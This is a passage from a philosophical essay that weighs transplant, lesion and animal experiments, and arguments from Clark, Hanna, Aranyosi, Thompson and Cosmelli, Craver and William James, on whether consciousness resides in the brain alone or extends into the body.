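The second step, an ordinary lesion experiment, shows that the hamster needs its SCN to have a daily rhythm, but the SCN might just pass on a rhythm that arises somewhere else. The fourth step makes that very unlikely, because the new tissue determined the cycle's length. Ralph and colleagues also did the reverse, putting normal tissue into mutant hamsters, and the new rhythm always had the donor's cycle length. *Time-Restricted G-Protein Signaling Pathways via GPR176, Gz, and RGS16 Set the Pace* reports that when later researchers gave SCN tissue to mice that had no working clock anywhere else in the body, these mice also began to run at regular times.

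The hamster researchers knew the donor's trait in advance, could say exactly how it would show up in the recipient, and measured it with a running wheel. They didn't have to search for a match after the transplant, as the heart studies did with recipients' tastes and dreams.

The experiment shows where the timing comes from, but not where the hamster's experiences are. The SCN may be more like a timer on a lamp than the bulb, because it seems to control behaviour partly by releasing chemicals into the surrounding tissue. *Non-visual opsins and their role in circadian photoentrainment* describes grafts sealed inside a membrane that chemicals could pass through but nerve fibres couldn't. These grafts still restored some of the hamsters' rhythm.

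### Chickens that crow like quail

The neuroscientist Evan Balaban and colleagues transferred behaviour more complicated than a daily rhythm between species by putting quail brain tissue into chickens. A chicken's crow usually has one part, and the bird keeps its head fairly steady while crowing. A quail's crow has two or three parts, and the quail bobs its head rapidly up and down.

Balaban opened a small window in a chicken's egg, cut out part of the embryo's developing brain and replaced it with the same part from a quail embryo. After the chicks hatched, the researchers gave them testosterone, which makes even very young birds crow within a day or two. Balaban (2005) recounts in *Brain switching* that chicks with tissue from the rear part of a quail's midbrain crowed with a quail's timing. Neither grafts of forebrain tissue nor grafts from one chicken to another affected crowing, so the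 surgery alone did not cause the change in timing.

Tissue from lower in the brainstem gave chicks the quail's head movements instead. Time's *COCK-A-DOODLE QUAIL* describes some chicks that bobbed their heads like quail, and others that stood like chickens but sang the quail's three notes. Crowing looks like a single behaviour, but it therefore depends on at least two areas of the brain. The chicks with quail brainstem tissue bobbed their heads when they crowed but not when they yawned, so the chicken's own brain still controlled when they made the movement.

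Grafts can also change how a bird responds to what it hears. *Transferring an Inborn Auditory Perceptual Predisposition with Interspecies Brain Transplants* reports that chickens with certain quail grafts had a quail's inborn preference for particular sounds. Their own calls had not changed to match, so they can't have learned the preference from hearing themselves. Such a preference is closer to a mental trait than crowing is, but it does not show what hearing the sound is like for the bird.

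In the 1970s Paul Pietsch replaced the whole brains of young salamanders, which eat worms, with those of frog tadpoles, which eat algae. According to Balaban, eight of the 12 animals never regained consciousness. The other four could swim and would inspect a worm, but they never ate one, and Pietsch had to force-feed them. Salamanders that received another salamander's brain began eating normally after about three weeks. The four with tadpole brains didn't eat anything else either, so the experiment doesn't show that the tadpole's diet moved with its brain. The new brain may just have failed to connect properly with the salamander's mouth and gut.

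In one experiment, a brain graft may have changed behaviour partly by affecting the rest of the body. Manfred Gahr gave male quail embryos the forebrains of females. As adults, these males could crow, but they showed no interest in mating and their testes had shrunk. Gahr proposed that the female tissue signalled too weakly to keep the testes working. If so, the graft may have changed the birds' behaviour through their hormones, which would mean that even a trait that moves with brain tissue can depend on other organs.

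In all these experiments with birds, the traits were inborn and the researchers operated on embryos, whose brains then developed around the graft. The experiments support the claim that brain tissue controls behavior in specific ways. They don't show that a graft can carry memories, because none of them found that a chicken given brain tissue from a trained quail knew what the quail had learned.

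### Dopamine cells for Parkinson's disease

Doctors have also put new neurons into human brains. People with Parkinson's disease lose neurons that supply dopamine to the putamen, an area deep in the brain that helps control movement. This loss makes them slow and stiff, and many develop a tremor.

Two teams published trials of replacement cells in 2025. Viviane Tabar and colleagues treated 12 people in the United States and Canada with cells grown from human embryonic stem cells. After 18 months the cells had caused no serious problems, and brain scans suggested that some had survived and were making dopamine. The seven patients on the higher dose improved by an average of about 23 points on a standard movement scale from 0 to 132. In Japan, Nobukatsu Sawamoto and colleagues treated seven people with cells made by turning an adult donor's blood cells back into stem cells. Of the six they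 assessed for improvement, four moved better after two years when tested without their usual drugs.

Neither team compared these patients with others who had a fake operation, which matters in Parkinson's disease. In an earlier trial of fetal tissue, surgeons drilled holes in some patients' skulls without implanting anything. Cynthia McRae and colleagues (2004) found that a year later, patients who believed they had received the tissue reported a better quality of life than those who believed they hadn't, regardless of which operation they had. Beliefs about a new heart could affect recipients similarly.

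Even if the new dopamine cells work, they don't transfer anyone else's mind to the patient. The researchers grew them in a laboratory from the Japanese donor's blood. The cells had never been part of a working brain, so no experience had shaped their connections. They mainly supply dopamine, which the patient's own circuits need. If a pianist with Parkinson's plays better after the operation, she has regained the use of her own skill rather than acquired the donor's.

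A graft of mature cortex from an adult, with its internal connections intact, would be a very different test. If memories depend on how neurons connect, such tissue might carry some of the donor's memories. But nobody knows how to do such a graft, since the surgeon would have to cut most of the tissue's links with the rest of the donor's brain, and the recipient's brain would have to use the connections that remained.

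### Robert White's monkeys

No surgeon has transplanted a human brain. In the closest animal experiments, surgeons transplanted either an isolated brain or a whole head. In the 1960s the American neurosurgeon Robert White took brains out of dogs and connected each one to the blood vessels in another dog's neck. The brains continued to produce electrical activity, but they had no eyes, ears or muscles, so, as with an isolated human hemisphere, nobody could tell whether they were having experiences.

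In 1970 White's team in Cleveland cut off the head of one monkey and joined it to the body of another. They connected the blood vessels but could not reconnect the spinal cord, so the monkey could not move or feel anything below the neck. When it woke up, it followed people with its eyes, chewed food and tried to bite. Accounts differ on how long the monkeys survived, but none seems to have lived more than about nine days.

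The monkey's behaviour is good evidence that a primate can stay awake and respond to its surroundings with another animal's heart, lungs and blood. The experiment goes further than a heart transplant because it replaced everything below the neck. But the new body was alive and supplied the brain with the blood it needed, so the experiment doesn't show that a brain could be conscious without a body.

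White's experiment also doesn't show that the monkey kept its memories or character. He would have needed to teach it something before the operation, such as which of two boxes contained food, and then test whether it still knew afterwards. He also moved the eyes, ears and face along with the brain, so he could not separate the brain's contribution from that of the rest of the head. Most people would probably still guess that the monkey remembered its old cage and not the other monkey's. We could make the same guess about a person, but whether that person would be the donor of the head or the owner of the body is a further question, which philosophers usually approach through imagined brain transplants.

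### Flatworms that regrow their heads

Some animals seem to keep memories after losing their brain. Planarians are small flatworms that can regrow a head, including the brain, in about two weeks. In the 1950s and 1960s, the American psychologist James McConnell claimed that trained planarians still remembered their training after regrowing their heads, but other researchers had trouble repeating his results.

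Tal Shomrat and Michael Levin (2013) tried again, using cameras and computers to reduce the risk that their hopes would affect the results. They fed one group of worms in dishes with rough floors and another in smooth dishes. Then they put each worm in a rough dish with a piece of liver under a bright light, which planarians normally avoid. The worms used to rough floors started eating sooner.

The researchers then cut off the worms' heads and waited for new ones to grow. At first the trained worms did not do clearly better than the others. But after each worm had eaten once more in a rough dish, the trained worms were faster. The training had apparently left some trace in the surviving part of the body, and this trace made relearning easier.

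This is a problem for anyone who thinks that every effect of learning is in the brain. It is less of a problem for step (2), because a planarian's body contains two long nerve cords and many other neurons, which may have held the trace, while a human toe has nothing comparable. The worms may also have learned something very simple, such as not to be disturbed by a rough surface, and changes in the nerves of the skin might be enough for that. They showed the effect only after they had grown a new brain, so the experiment suggests that a body can influence how a new brain develops or learns, but not that a worm can remember without a head.

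### Memory in kidney cells

People usually remember more if they spread their study over several days than if they cram it into one. Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in two kinds of human cells grown in a dish, neither of which was working as neurons. One kind came from a kidney and the other from a tumour of nerve tissue. The researchers altered the cells to make a glowing protein whenever a gene pathway that neurons use in forming memories switched on, then exposed them to chemicals that imitate some of the signals a neuron receives during learning. Four short pulses with gaps between them made the cells glow more strongly, and for longer, than a single pulse of the same total length.

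The cells' response therefore depended on the timing of past events, and the effect lasted at least a day. If "memory" just means a lasting change, caused by past events, that affects later responses, then kidney cells have it. So do skin that tans after a week in the sun and the immune cells that caused the liver recipient's peanut allergy.

Much more happens when a woman remembers her first day at school. She can picture the classroom, knows that she was there, and can connect the memory with what happened next. She can talk about it, feel embarrassed by it or decide to look up an old friend. A lasting change in a cell might help make this possible, but one changed cell doesn't contain her picture of the classroom, just as one dot of ink doesn't contain the face in a newspaper photograph.

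RNA experiments raise the same issue. In 2018 David Glanzman and colleagues gave sea slugs electric shocks, which made them pull in part of their body for longer when touched. When the researchers injected RNA from these slugs into slugs that had never been shocked, the second group also reacted for longer. This is some of the best evidence that a molecule can carry an effect of experience from one animal to another. But the RNA seems to have carried a general increase in sensitivity. Nobody has shown that the second group remembered a shock, and the RNA came from nerve tissue.

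Even a memory that guides complicated behaviour need not be conscious. H.M., the patient with severe memory loss, got better at mirror drawing although he could not remember practising. If that can happen in a person who is awake and talking, a stored change in a dish of kidney cells is very little reason to think the cells feel anything.

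## Whether the body causes consciousness or is part of it

Some philosophers accept the neurological evidence from strokes, amputations and severed spinal cords, but still think that consciousness takes place partly in the heart, the gut or the nerves of the leg. The dispute is about step (3) of the argument about brains and toes, which moves from what consciousness depends on to where it is. Their opponents hold the brain-only view, that only processes in the brain or central nervous system are part of consciousness, while the rest of the body can only cause or sustain it.

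The philosopher Alva Noë argued in *Action in Perception* (2004) that seeing is something people do with their whole bodies. On his account, to see a cup, a person has to know how its appearance will change as they move. Some of his evidence came from blind people who wore a camera that sent patterns to a pad of small stimulators on the back or tongue. With practice, they noticed the touch less, began to have something like sight, and ducked when a ball came towards their heads. These changes came only after they had started to learn how moving the camera changed the pattern.

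Ned Block replied in a 2005 review that Noë had confused the causes of an experience with its constituents. Moving the camera may have trained these people's brains, and the trained brains may then have produced the experience without further help from the body. Block thinks the smallest set of things that would guarantee a given experience includes nothing outside the brain, a claim that Thompson and Cosmelli quote and dispute in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011). If a brain in exactly the right state formed by chance out of drifting particles, Block thinks it would have the experience even though it had never had a body.

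Block identifies a gap in Noë's argument, but he doesn't show that the body is only a cause of consciousness. Nobody can examine a brain that formed by chance, so his example of one mostly reflects what he already believes about brains.

### Whether the body is too slow

Andy Clark also thinks the brain-only view is probably right, but he doesn't rely on imaginary brains. In *Spreading the Joy?* (2009), he points out a flaw in the familiar story of a brain kept alive in a vat while a computer feeds it the signals a body normally would. Suppose the part of the brain that handles movement is damaged, and the vat's machinery does that part's work. The brain would then experience movement, but this wouldn't show that the damaged part contributes nothing to the experience in an ordinary brain, because the machinery has replaced it. Likewise, a vat that does all the work of a body can't show that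 the body contributes nothing.

Clark's own argument is about speed, and builds on a suggestion by the philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith:

1. Conscious experience may require separate groups of neurons to fire in step, to within about a millisecond.
2. Muscles and other moving parts of the body have mass, so they can't pass on changes that fast.
3. If so, what happens in them can drive the neurons but can't join in the process that makes up the experience.

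Clark compares the body to a wall that lets through the slow bass vibrations of a neighbour's music but blocks the fast treble ones. Signals from the body can still shape an experience in great detail, but this does not show that the body is part of the experience. A television picture also follows the broadcast signal in detail, though the transmitter is not part of the picture.

The first step is the weakest, because it relies on one family of theories about how the brain combines information, and those theories may be wrong. Clark therefore says "probably". He also limits the conclusion to people as they were in 2009, since a fast enough link between brains and machines might one day let consciousness extend further. Vold, in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, thinks the prospect of such technology is a reason to doubt the argument itself.

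Thompson and Cosmelli object that the body isn't always slow. Light passes through the eye in a fraction of the time that neurons take to build up coordinated activity. That is true, but Clark is mainly writing about loops that run out through the muscles and back, and these are slow. It takes about a fifth of a second just to start moving the eyes towards something new.

Nerves are faster than muscles, so Clark's argument doesn't exclude them as easily. Even so, the slow pain fibres carry signals at roughly one metre per second. If the path from a toe to the spinal cord is about a metre long, the signal takes about a second, a thousand times longer than the millisecond in the first step. The fastest touch signals still need around 40 milliseconds to get from the foot to the cortex. But distant areas of the cortex also take several milliseconds to affect each other, and some of them still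 fire in synchrony, so a delay alone doesn't exclude the nerves.

Thompson and Cosmelli have a better objection. They distinguish why a person has one experience rather than another, such as seeing a face rather than a house, from why the person is conscious at all. What we see can change several times a second, but most people stay awake for many hours at a time. Slow processes in the body could therefore be part of what keeps them conscious, even if they are too slow to be part of seeing a face. Clark's argument doesn't exclude this possibility, but anyone who believes it needs evidence that these processes are more than background conditions.

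### Consciousness throughout the living body

Hanna claims to have such evidence. He defends the whole-body view, that processes throughout the living body are part of consciousness. On this view, only the whole animal is conscious, and neither its liver nor its brain is conscious on its own. The animal is conscious with all its vital organs, much as a woman walks with her legs, hips and spine.

Hanna's claim that losing a limb changes the mind is correct in one sense, because an amputee can no longer feel the ground under the missing foot. But the brain-only view predicts the same thing, because the foot has stopped sending signals to the brain. To separate the two views, we would need a person who had lost a foot but whose brain activity was unchanged. Phantom limbs are the closest case, and they count somewhat against Hanna, because people can still feel a foot that no longer exists.

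People with donor hearts and livers are clearly conscious, which seems to be a harder test for the whole-body view. Hanna gives the same answer as for limbs, "The mere matter doesn't really matter," meaning that a new heart with the same causal powers can take over the old one's role in consciousness.

However, replacement hearts lack some of the original heart's causal powers. Surgeons cut the nerves to a donor heart, and these grow back slowly and only partly. For months, at least, the brain can't speed the heart up directly or get nerve signals from it. The pumps that kept Craig Lewis alive didn't beat, yet he was conscious. Hanna could say that Lewis's experience must have changed, or that only some of the heart's powers matter, such as keeping the blood moving. But if moving the blood is enough, the heart seems to be a background condition, like the lamp's power station.

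Hanna also argues that consciousness must involve every vital organ because the whole animal dies if one fails and nothing replaces it. The animal also dies without air, but Hanna doesn't count the air in the room as part of consciousness. The argument therefore shows only that consciousness depends on the organs, and gives no reason to draw the boundary of consciousness at the skin.

Hanna also argues that craving a plate of spaghetti, having eaten just enough and feeling stuffed are very different experiences, and he thinks the gut largely determines which one a person has. The brain is involved each time, but he compares it to a chief executive who signs every decision and often just carries out what the shareholders want. This is a fair warning against giving the brain credit for everything it takes part in, but the gut could control an experience without being part of it.

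To answer Clark, Hanna distinguishes two kinds of consciousness. The fast kind happens in the brain and central nervous system, and people can notice and describe it. The slow kind happens throughout the body, and people have it without reflecting on it. For example, he believes that someone who drives and drinks hot coffee while thinking hard about philosophy is conscious of steering and of holding the cup, without paying attention to either. He explains blindsight similarly, as real visual experience that the patient can't reflect on, and says that patients like H.M. consciously remember skills they don't know they have learned.

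Even if Hanna is right about all these cases, they don't support the whole-body view, because these abilities depend heavily on the brain. He himself suggests that the visual processing in blindsight takes place in the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the cerebrum. Such cases could show that more of what happens in the brain is conscious than people can report, but not that anything in the liver is conscious.

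Reflexes are the exception, because some need only the spinal cord. People pull their hands away from a hot pan before the brain has time to process the burn, and Hanna thinks they are already conscious in the slow way by then. But as Huxley pointed out, men with cord injuries say they feel nothing when a pinch makes a leg jerk. Hanna would have to say that such a man was conscious of the pinch but couldn't know it, a claim as hard to disprove as Pflüger's about headless frogs.

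### Nerves outside the brain and spinal cord

The philosopher István Aranyosi makes a more limited claim in *The Peripheral Mind* (2013), where he also reflects on a period when he had a severe disease of the peripheral nerves. He thinks these nerves are part of the experiences they normally help to produce, so that when someone stubs a toe, the pain is partly in the nerve fibres of the foot and leg. In the chapter "Toward a Well-Innervated Philosophy of Mind", he complains that philosophers treat these nerves as just cables, and describes pain instead as a state of the whole nervous system.

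This idea has some appeal because different fibres produce different pains. If a tight cuff presses on a nerve for long enough, the fast pain fibres stop working before the slow ones. For a while, a pinprick then causes only the duller pain that normally follows the sharp first one. So the character of a pain depends in detail on which fibres are active. This sort of dependence counts as a sign of location in step (3), but it can also hold for something that is only a cause, as with the lamp's coloured shade.

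Aranyosi's main argument starts from an illusion that Aristotle described. If you cross two fingers and touch both tips with one pencil, it often feels like two pencils. According to Madary's (2014) review, *The Peripheral Mind*, which shares its title with Aranyosi's book, Aranyosi relies on an experiment in which people who kept their fingers crossed for a long time lost the illusion. He infers that the illusion's only cause is that most people's fingertips have never had this kind of practice, and from this he concludes that the present activity in the finger nerves must be part of the experience. Madary objects that events usually have several causes. A dry summer and a dropped match can both cause a forest fire, and finding one cause doesn't make the other part of the fire.

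In another review called *The Peripheral Mind*, Elpidorou (2015) tests Aranyosi's claim against three kinds of experience that may occur without activity in the relevant peripheral nerves.

The first is the phosphene, a flash of light that people see when something other than light stimulates the visual system. In 2008 Ryota Kanai and colleagues produced phosphenes by passing a weak alternating current through the scalp over the visual cortex. If the current worked by stimulating the cortex directly, the eye was not involved. Aranyosi cites other researchers who think the current spread to the retina, the layer of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye. He counts the retina and optic nerve as peripheral, although anatomists usually class them as part of the central nervous system.

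Elpidorou regards the source of Kanai's phosphenes as an open question. Electrodes placed directly on the cortex avoid much of this difficulty. Brindley and Lewin's blind patient saw spots of light in different places depending on which electrode they switched on, and these places roughly matched the known map of the visual field on the cortex. Current leaking to her eyes is unlikely to explain this pattern.

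Dreams are a more familiar test, since people see colours and faces in them with their eyes shut. Some patients who have lost part or all of the primary visual cortex also dream in pictures, so visual experience seems able to occur without the eyes or the first area of the cortex that normally handles their signals. Aranyosi leaves dreams out of his theory, which covers only experiences that people "typically" have through their senses. Elpidorou asks why we should then accept the theory. If the central nervous system is enough for seeing red in a dream, it is simpler to suppose that it also makes up the experience of seeing red when awake, and that the eyes only cause that experience.

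Clark warns against careless versions of this argument, such as inferring that the auditory cortex is never part of an experience because some experiences occur without it. Elpidorou's version avoids this mistake because it compares experiences of the same kind. If people regularly heard tunes without using the auditory cortex, we would have some reason to doubt that it was part of hearing a tune. Aranyosi could still say that dreamed red and waking red are different kinds of experience that merely seem alike, as disjunctivists say of hallucinations and perceptions. Dreams are often vague enough to make this believable, but he would need to explain why the two seem so similar.

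Elpidorou thinks pain is the most serious problem. Some people feel pain in their legs after an injury has completely severed the spinal cord. The nerves in their legs may still be active, but their signals can't travel up the cord to the brain. Strokes can also cause lasting pain in an uninjured part of the body. Doctors think these patients' pain comes from disturbed activity in the brain or in the part of the cord still connected to it.

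These patients still have other peripheral nerves, including those that join the cord just above the injury, and activity in them might contribute to the pain. But it would be odd to say that a pain in the foot was partly in a nerve of the chest. The case against Aranyosi is therefore strong as far as the leg's nerves are concerned, though it doesn't show that a person could feel pain with no peripheral nerves at all.

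He might also exclude these pains from his theory as atypical. But that would conflict with what he says about the philosopher David Lewis's imaginary man, who feels pain whenever he takes moderate exercise on an empty stomach, and whose pain makes him think about mathematics instead of distracting him. Aranyosi says this man can't be in pain, partly because moderate exercise doesn't activate the nerve fibres that detect injury. By that standard, a woman who feels burning in her legs after a complete spinal cord injury might not be in pain either, though she would probably disagree. If Aranyosi treats her as an exception, activity in those fibres isn't essential to pain, and he loses this reason for saying that Lewis's man feels none.

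### A vat that does the work of a body

Thompson and Cosmelli ask how an engineer would build a brain in a vat, and they think the finished vat would be a body.

The brain would first need blood or something like it. A drop in supply affects the brain quickly, which is why people can feel dizzy after standing up too fast. The supply also has to vary by area, since active areas quickly receive more blood. The vat would therefore need fine vessels that respond to local activity, a pump, and a way to add oxygen and sugar and remove waste.

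An operator couldn't run all this from outside, because the brain is always active and its needs change from moment to moment in ways nobody could predict exactly. The brain would have to help regulate the machinery that kept it alive, as it now helps regulate the heart and lungs. To have ordinary experiences, it would also need signals that changed correctly whenever it tried to move its eyes or hands. Thompson and Cosmelli think the best and probably the only way to provide them would be to give the brain real sense organs and limbs that it could control. They conclude that we can't separate the brain from the body to find out what it does alone, and that the smallest system capable of consciousness probably includes a living body or something that works like one.

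Thompson and Cosmelli's account gives good reason to doubt that the brain-in-a-vat experiment would be easy, even with enough funding. But it doesn't show that the body is part of consciousness. A lamp needs current from a power station, but the station isn't part of the lamp's light. Thompson and Cosmelli would reply that the brain and body regulate each other. Influence in both directions isn't enough either, because power stations also adjust their output when people switch lamps on and off.

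Thompson and Cosmelli accept part of this point. Following the philosopher Susan Hurley, they allow that a person's experience might never change without a change in the brain, even if nobody could separate the brain from the body. But they deny that we could explain consciousness by studying neurons alone. They may well be right, because no one can explain why a neuron keeps firing without mentioning blood. Still, an explanation of consciousness can mention things that aren't part of it, just as an explanation of a football match can mention the weather.

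Thompson and Cosmelli also compare a brain without a body to a stomach without one. Such a stomach might go through the same internal changes as one digesting a meal, but it wouldn't be digesting anything, because digestion needs food. Similarly, if perception is an exchange between an animal and its surroundings, a brain on its own can't perceive. But not all experience is perception. A woman dreaming of a kitchen is having an experience, though she has little exchange with any kitchen. Dreams don't refute Thompson and Cosmelli's view, because they count dreaming as one of the ways a living body regulates itself. But dreams do show that the comparison with digestion works less well for consciousness in general than for perception.

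Their surrogate body would need a pump but not toes. So even if they are right that consciousness requires a body, it doesn't follow that every part of an ordinary body is a constituent of consciousness.

### A test for constituents

Neither side has so far offered a general way to tell a constituent from a cause. The best-known proposal comes from the philosopher Carl Craver, who in 2007 described how biologists decide which parts of an animal belong to the mechanism behind something it does. He called his test mutual manipulability. A component X is a constituent of an activity Y if

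- X is a part of the thing that does Y,
- changing X in the right way changes Y, and
- changing Y in the right way changes X.

If you remove the chain from a moving bicycle, the bicycle slows down and stops. If you pedal harder to make the bicycle go faster, the chain moves faster too, so the chain passes the test. The bell is also part of the bicycle, but it fails the test because ringing it doesn't affect the speed. Neuroscientists use similar pairs of experiments. They damage a rat's hippocampus and find that the rat gets worse at learning its way around. Then they set a healthy rat to learn a maze and find that its hippocampus becomes more active.

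The test is hard to apply to changes in the whole. For it to work as Craver intended, one would need to change the whole and see a part respond, without having acted on the parts directly. But you can't make a bicycle go faster without doing something to one of its parts, such as the pedals. If the chain then speeds up, this may be because turning the pedals pulls on it, which is ordinary causation between parts. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes several things at once. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* explains that every intervention that might reveal a constituent is fat-handed, so the results can always be interpreted in more than one way.

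Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that this problem is theoretical as well as practical. Craver took his idea of an intervention from a theory of causation. If we apply that theory strictly, they say, either nothing is ever a constituent or being a constituent is just one way of being a cause. Craver returns to these criticisms with Glennan and Povich in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021), and still holds that science needs an account of which parts belong to a mechanism.

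Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, propose an inference to the best explanation instead of a decisive experiment. If we never manage to change a whole without also changing some of its parts, however we try, the best explanation is that those parts make it up. Step (3) is an inference of the same general kind.

Craver's first condition raises a further problem for consciousness because it assumes the answer. Suppose a man becomes depressed and stops washing up, and the state of his kitchen makes him more depressed. Changing either his mood or the kitchen then changes the other. We don't conclude that the dirty plates are part of his depression, because they are not part of him. The heart is part of him, but Clark and Hanna disagree about whether it is part of what has the experience or only supports it.

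Kriegel, in *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, raises a similar doubt about the brain. Suppose we find the brain activity that always goes with seeing red. It might make up the experience, as materialists think, or cause it, as many dualists think. A cause normally comes before its effect, so researchers could look for a short delay between the two. They can time brain activity with instruments, but to time the experience they have to rely on the person noticing it, which also takes time. They can't work out how long the noticing takes unless they already know whether the brain activity behind the noticing causes it or makes it up. The body is therefore not at a special disadvantage, because no experiment has proved that brain activity is part of consciousness either.

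Madary suggests that the distinction between causes and constituents may be a poor fit for science, since physics and chemistry do without it. Researchers could instead ask which models of the mind work best, and some of these would include peripheral nerves. That is sensible advice for research, but without the distinction we can't say what it would mean for an experience to be in the brain and not in the toe.

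### Speeding up a mouse's heart

A recent experiment shows how the two sides can agree about every result but disagree about what it means. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, tested whether a racing heart can make an animal anxious. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the heart muscle of mice. Each mouse wore a small vest with a light that shone through the skin of its chest, and its heart beat once for every flash. The researchers raised the rate to 900 beats per minute for half a second at a time, with a second and a half between bursts. Other mice wore the same vests but didn't have the protein, so the light didn't affect their hearts.

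| What the mice faced | What the mice with racing hearts did |
|---|---|
| Two chambers, with the heart sped up in only one | Showed no preference for either |
| A raised maze with two walled arms and two open ones | Spent less time in the open arms than other mice |
| A lever that always gave water | Pressed it as often as other mice |
| The same lever, with a shock instead of water one time in ten | Pressed it less often, and three of the eight did not finish the session |

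The racing heart therefore changed the mice's behaviour only when there was something to fear. Bursts at 660 beats per minute, within a mouse's normal range, had no such effect.

Hsueh and colleagues then looked for the part of the brain responsible. The faster heartbeat made neurons more active in the posterior insula, the rear part of a fold of cortex that receives signals from inside the body. In another group of mice, they used a second light to silence this area while the heart raced. All six of these mice finished the lever task despite the shocks, though they pressed more slowly than they did without shocks. Only one of six mice with a working insula finished. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, did not have the same effect.

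Someone who holds the brain-only view will describe this as a chain of causes. The heart beats faster, signals from it reach the insula, and the brain produces anxiety if the place also seems dangerous. When the researchers silenced the insula, the mice's hearts still raced but they became bolder, as one would expect if the heart affects anxiety only through the brain.

Hanna can reply that silencing one constituent often disables the whole. Taking the chain off a bicycle makes the pedals useless, but the pedals were still part of how the bicycle moved. On Hanna's view, the heart and the insula can both be constituents of the mouse's anxiety. The heart passes both of Craver's tests of change, since speeding it up makes mice more anxious in a risky place and frightening a mouse speeds up its heart. Aranyosi could count the nerves that carry signals from the heart to the brain as constituents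 too, though Hsueh and colleagues did not establish which route the signals took.

The experiment fits Thompson and Cosmelli's view particularly well, because neither the heart nor the brain had its effect unless the other was involved and there was a threat in the surroundings. The need for a threat is a problem for Hanna and Aranyosi, because it means the open arms of the maze mattered as much as the heart did. If making a difference together with the brain made the heart a constituent of anxiety, it would make the maze one too, but Hanna insists that consciousness stops at the skin.

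The insula may be only a cause too. Silencing it in mice whose hearts were beating normally did not make them any less anxious about the maze or the shocks. Ordinary anxiety in a mouse evidently doesn't need this area, which may just pass on signals from the heart to wherever in the brain the anxiety occurs. The animals' behaviour is also our only evidence of what they felt, and a mouse can stay out of an open space without feeling what a frightened person feels.

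It would be more useful to compare anxiety with a racing heart and anxiety with a steady heart in people who can describe them. People who take beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, already offer something close to this comparison. They often say that their hands have stopped shaking and their hearts have stopped pounding but that they are still worried. A racing heart is therefore evidently not a necessary part of worry. The pounding is harder to classify because it is part of what panic feels like. The feeling of pounding may still occur in the brain, just as a pain can seem to be in a missing foot.

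## Whether the brain produces the mind or only transmits it

Someone can accept everything neurologists have discovered about lesions and still deny that the mind is in the brain. According to the transmission theory, the brain channels or limits a mind that it does not produce. Brain damage would change a person's mental life much as a crack in a stained-glass window changes the light in a church, even though the light comes from the sun. This is another challenge to step (3) of the argument about brains and toes. Hanna and Aranyosi thought that consciousness extends from the brain into the rest of the body, but on this theory its source may be outside the body.

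### James's prism and organ

William James, in *Human Immortality* (1898), asked whether brain science rules out life after death. He told his audience to accept, at least for the next hour, that "thought is a function of the brain". He then pointed out that "function" can mean several things:

- A kettle has a productive function, because it makes steam.
- The trigger of a crossbow has a releasing function. It removes whatever is holding the string, and the bow springs back by itself.
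- A prism has a transmissive function. It bends and sorts light that comes from somewhere else. The keys of a church organ similarly let air into one pipe or another, but the air comes from a chest behind them.

If the brain produces thought as a kettle produces steam, thought must stop when the brain does. If the brain only transmits thought, the brain's death would end one stream of consciousness in this world but leave the source intact. James pictured the material world as a veil in front of a larger mental reality, with brains as thin places in the veil where some of that reality comes through.

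James argued that science can't settle whether the brain produces consciousness or transmits it, because it shows only that consciousness changes when the brain does. We can partly understand how a kettle makes steam, since water and steam both consist of moving molecules. But nobody could explain how a brain makes an experience, so he thought production was as mysterious as transmission and the two theories were "exactly on a par" in debate. He also thought transmission had some advantages. Consciousness would not have to be created afresh in every brain, and the theory could help explain reports of mediums knowing things they had never seen or heard. James believed some of these reports.

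James is right that lesions alone can't refute the transmission theory. But one theory can be more likely than another even if both leave something unexplained. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieves pain decades before anyone could explain how.

### A damaged instrument

Later writers have compared the brain to a radio or television receiver. If you smash a television, the picture disappears but the broadcast continues. (Gregory used the radio to make a different point, that it is hard to tell what a part does by removing it.) In an older version of the idea, the mind is a pianist and the brain is the piano. If some of the keys are broken, the pianist plays badly but is as skilled as ever.

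Some brain damage, such as the damage that causes locked-in syndrome, takes away most of a patient's means of expression but leaves their thoughts intact. H.M.'s case was different. He could speak perfectly well but had nothing to say about a person he had met five minutes before. If he still had a memory of the meeting, he wasn't aware of it himself, so his problem was not just one of expression.

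The British philosopher C. D. Broad made this objection in 1925, and Gennaro and Fishman quote him at length. Broad imagined a cheerful, kind man who becomes gloomy and murderous after a head injury. On the instrument theory, his mind would still be cheerful and kind, but his damaged brain would make him express his kindness by attacking people with carving knives. Broad found this hard to believe. If it were true, we could never tell what anyone's character was really like.

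Gennaro and Fishman add that dualists usually rely on introspection, in which the mind doesn't seem physical. It would be strange for the same dualists to tell a woman with dementia that her mind is fine when she can feel that she is confused. Comparing the brain to a television has the same weakness, because a faulty set may lose its colour or sound but doesn't make the newsreader forget the morning's news.

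These objections are stronger against the piano analogy than against the prism analogy. James compared the brain to a prism or coloured glass, which changes the light itself, rather than to something that only carries messages to and from a finished mind. He could therefore agree that an injury changes a person's thoughts and not just their expression. But defending the transmission theory this way gives the brain a much larger role.

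Gennaro and Fishman review perception, memory, language, emotion, decision-making, moral judgement and personality, and find that brain damage can impair each of them. They argue that if a soul needs a brain for all of these, a soul without a brain would be hardly distinguishable from nothing. Broad allowed that a mind might keep some very general power of remembering while an injury put certain memories out of its reach, as a blindfold puts things out of sight. But he thought that what remained was too abstract to be called a mind.

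Something might still exist after the brain dies without being a person. In *Does Consciousness Depend on the Brain?*, Augustine, a critic of the belief in an afterlife, makes this point with James's own example, quoting the philosopher Corliss Lamont. If a living personality is like the red light that comes through red glass, then the light remains when the glass is broken, but it is no longer red.

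James's first critics had raised a similar objection. In the preface to his second edition, he replied that the source need not be one vast mind in which everyone dissolves. Each of us might have a larger self beyond the visible world, and our experiences might leave traces on it, like the stubs left in a chequebook after the cheques have gone. Those traces could amount to the memories that make someone the same person after death. This reply shows that the theory can allow for personal survival, but it gives no evidence that the traces exist. James also admitted that the comparison did not explain how the process worked.

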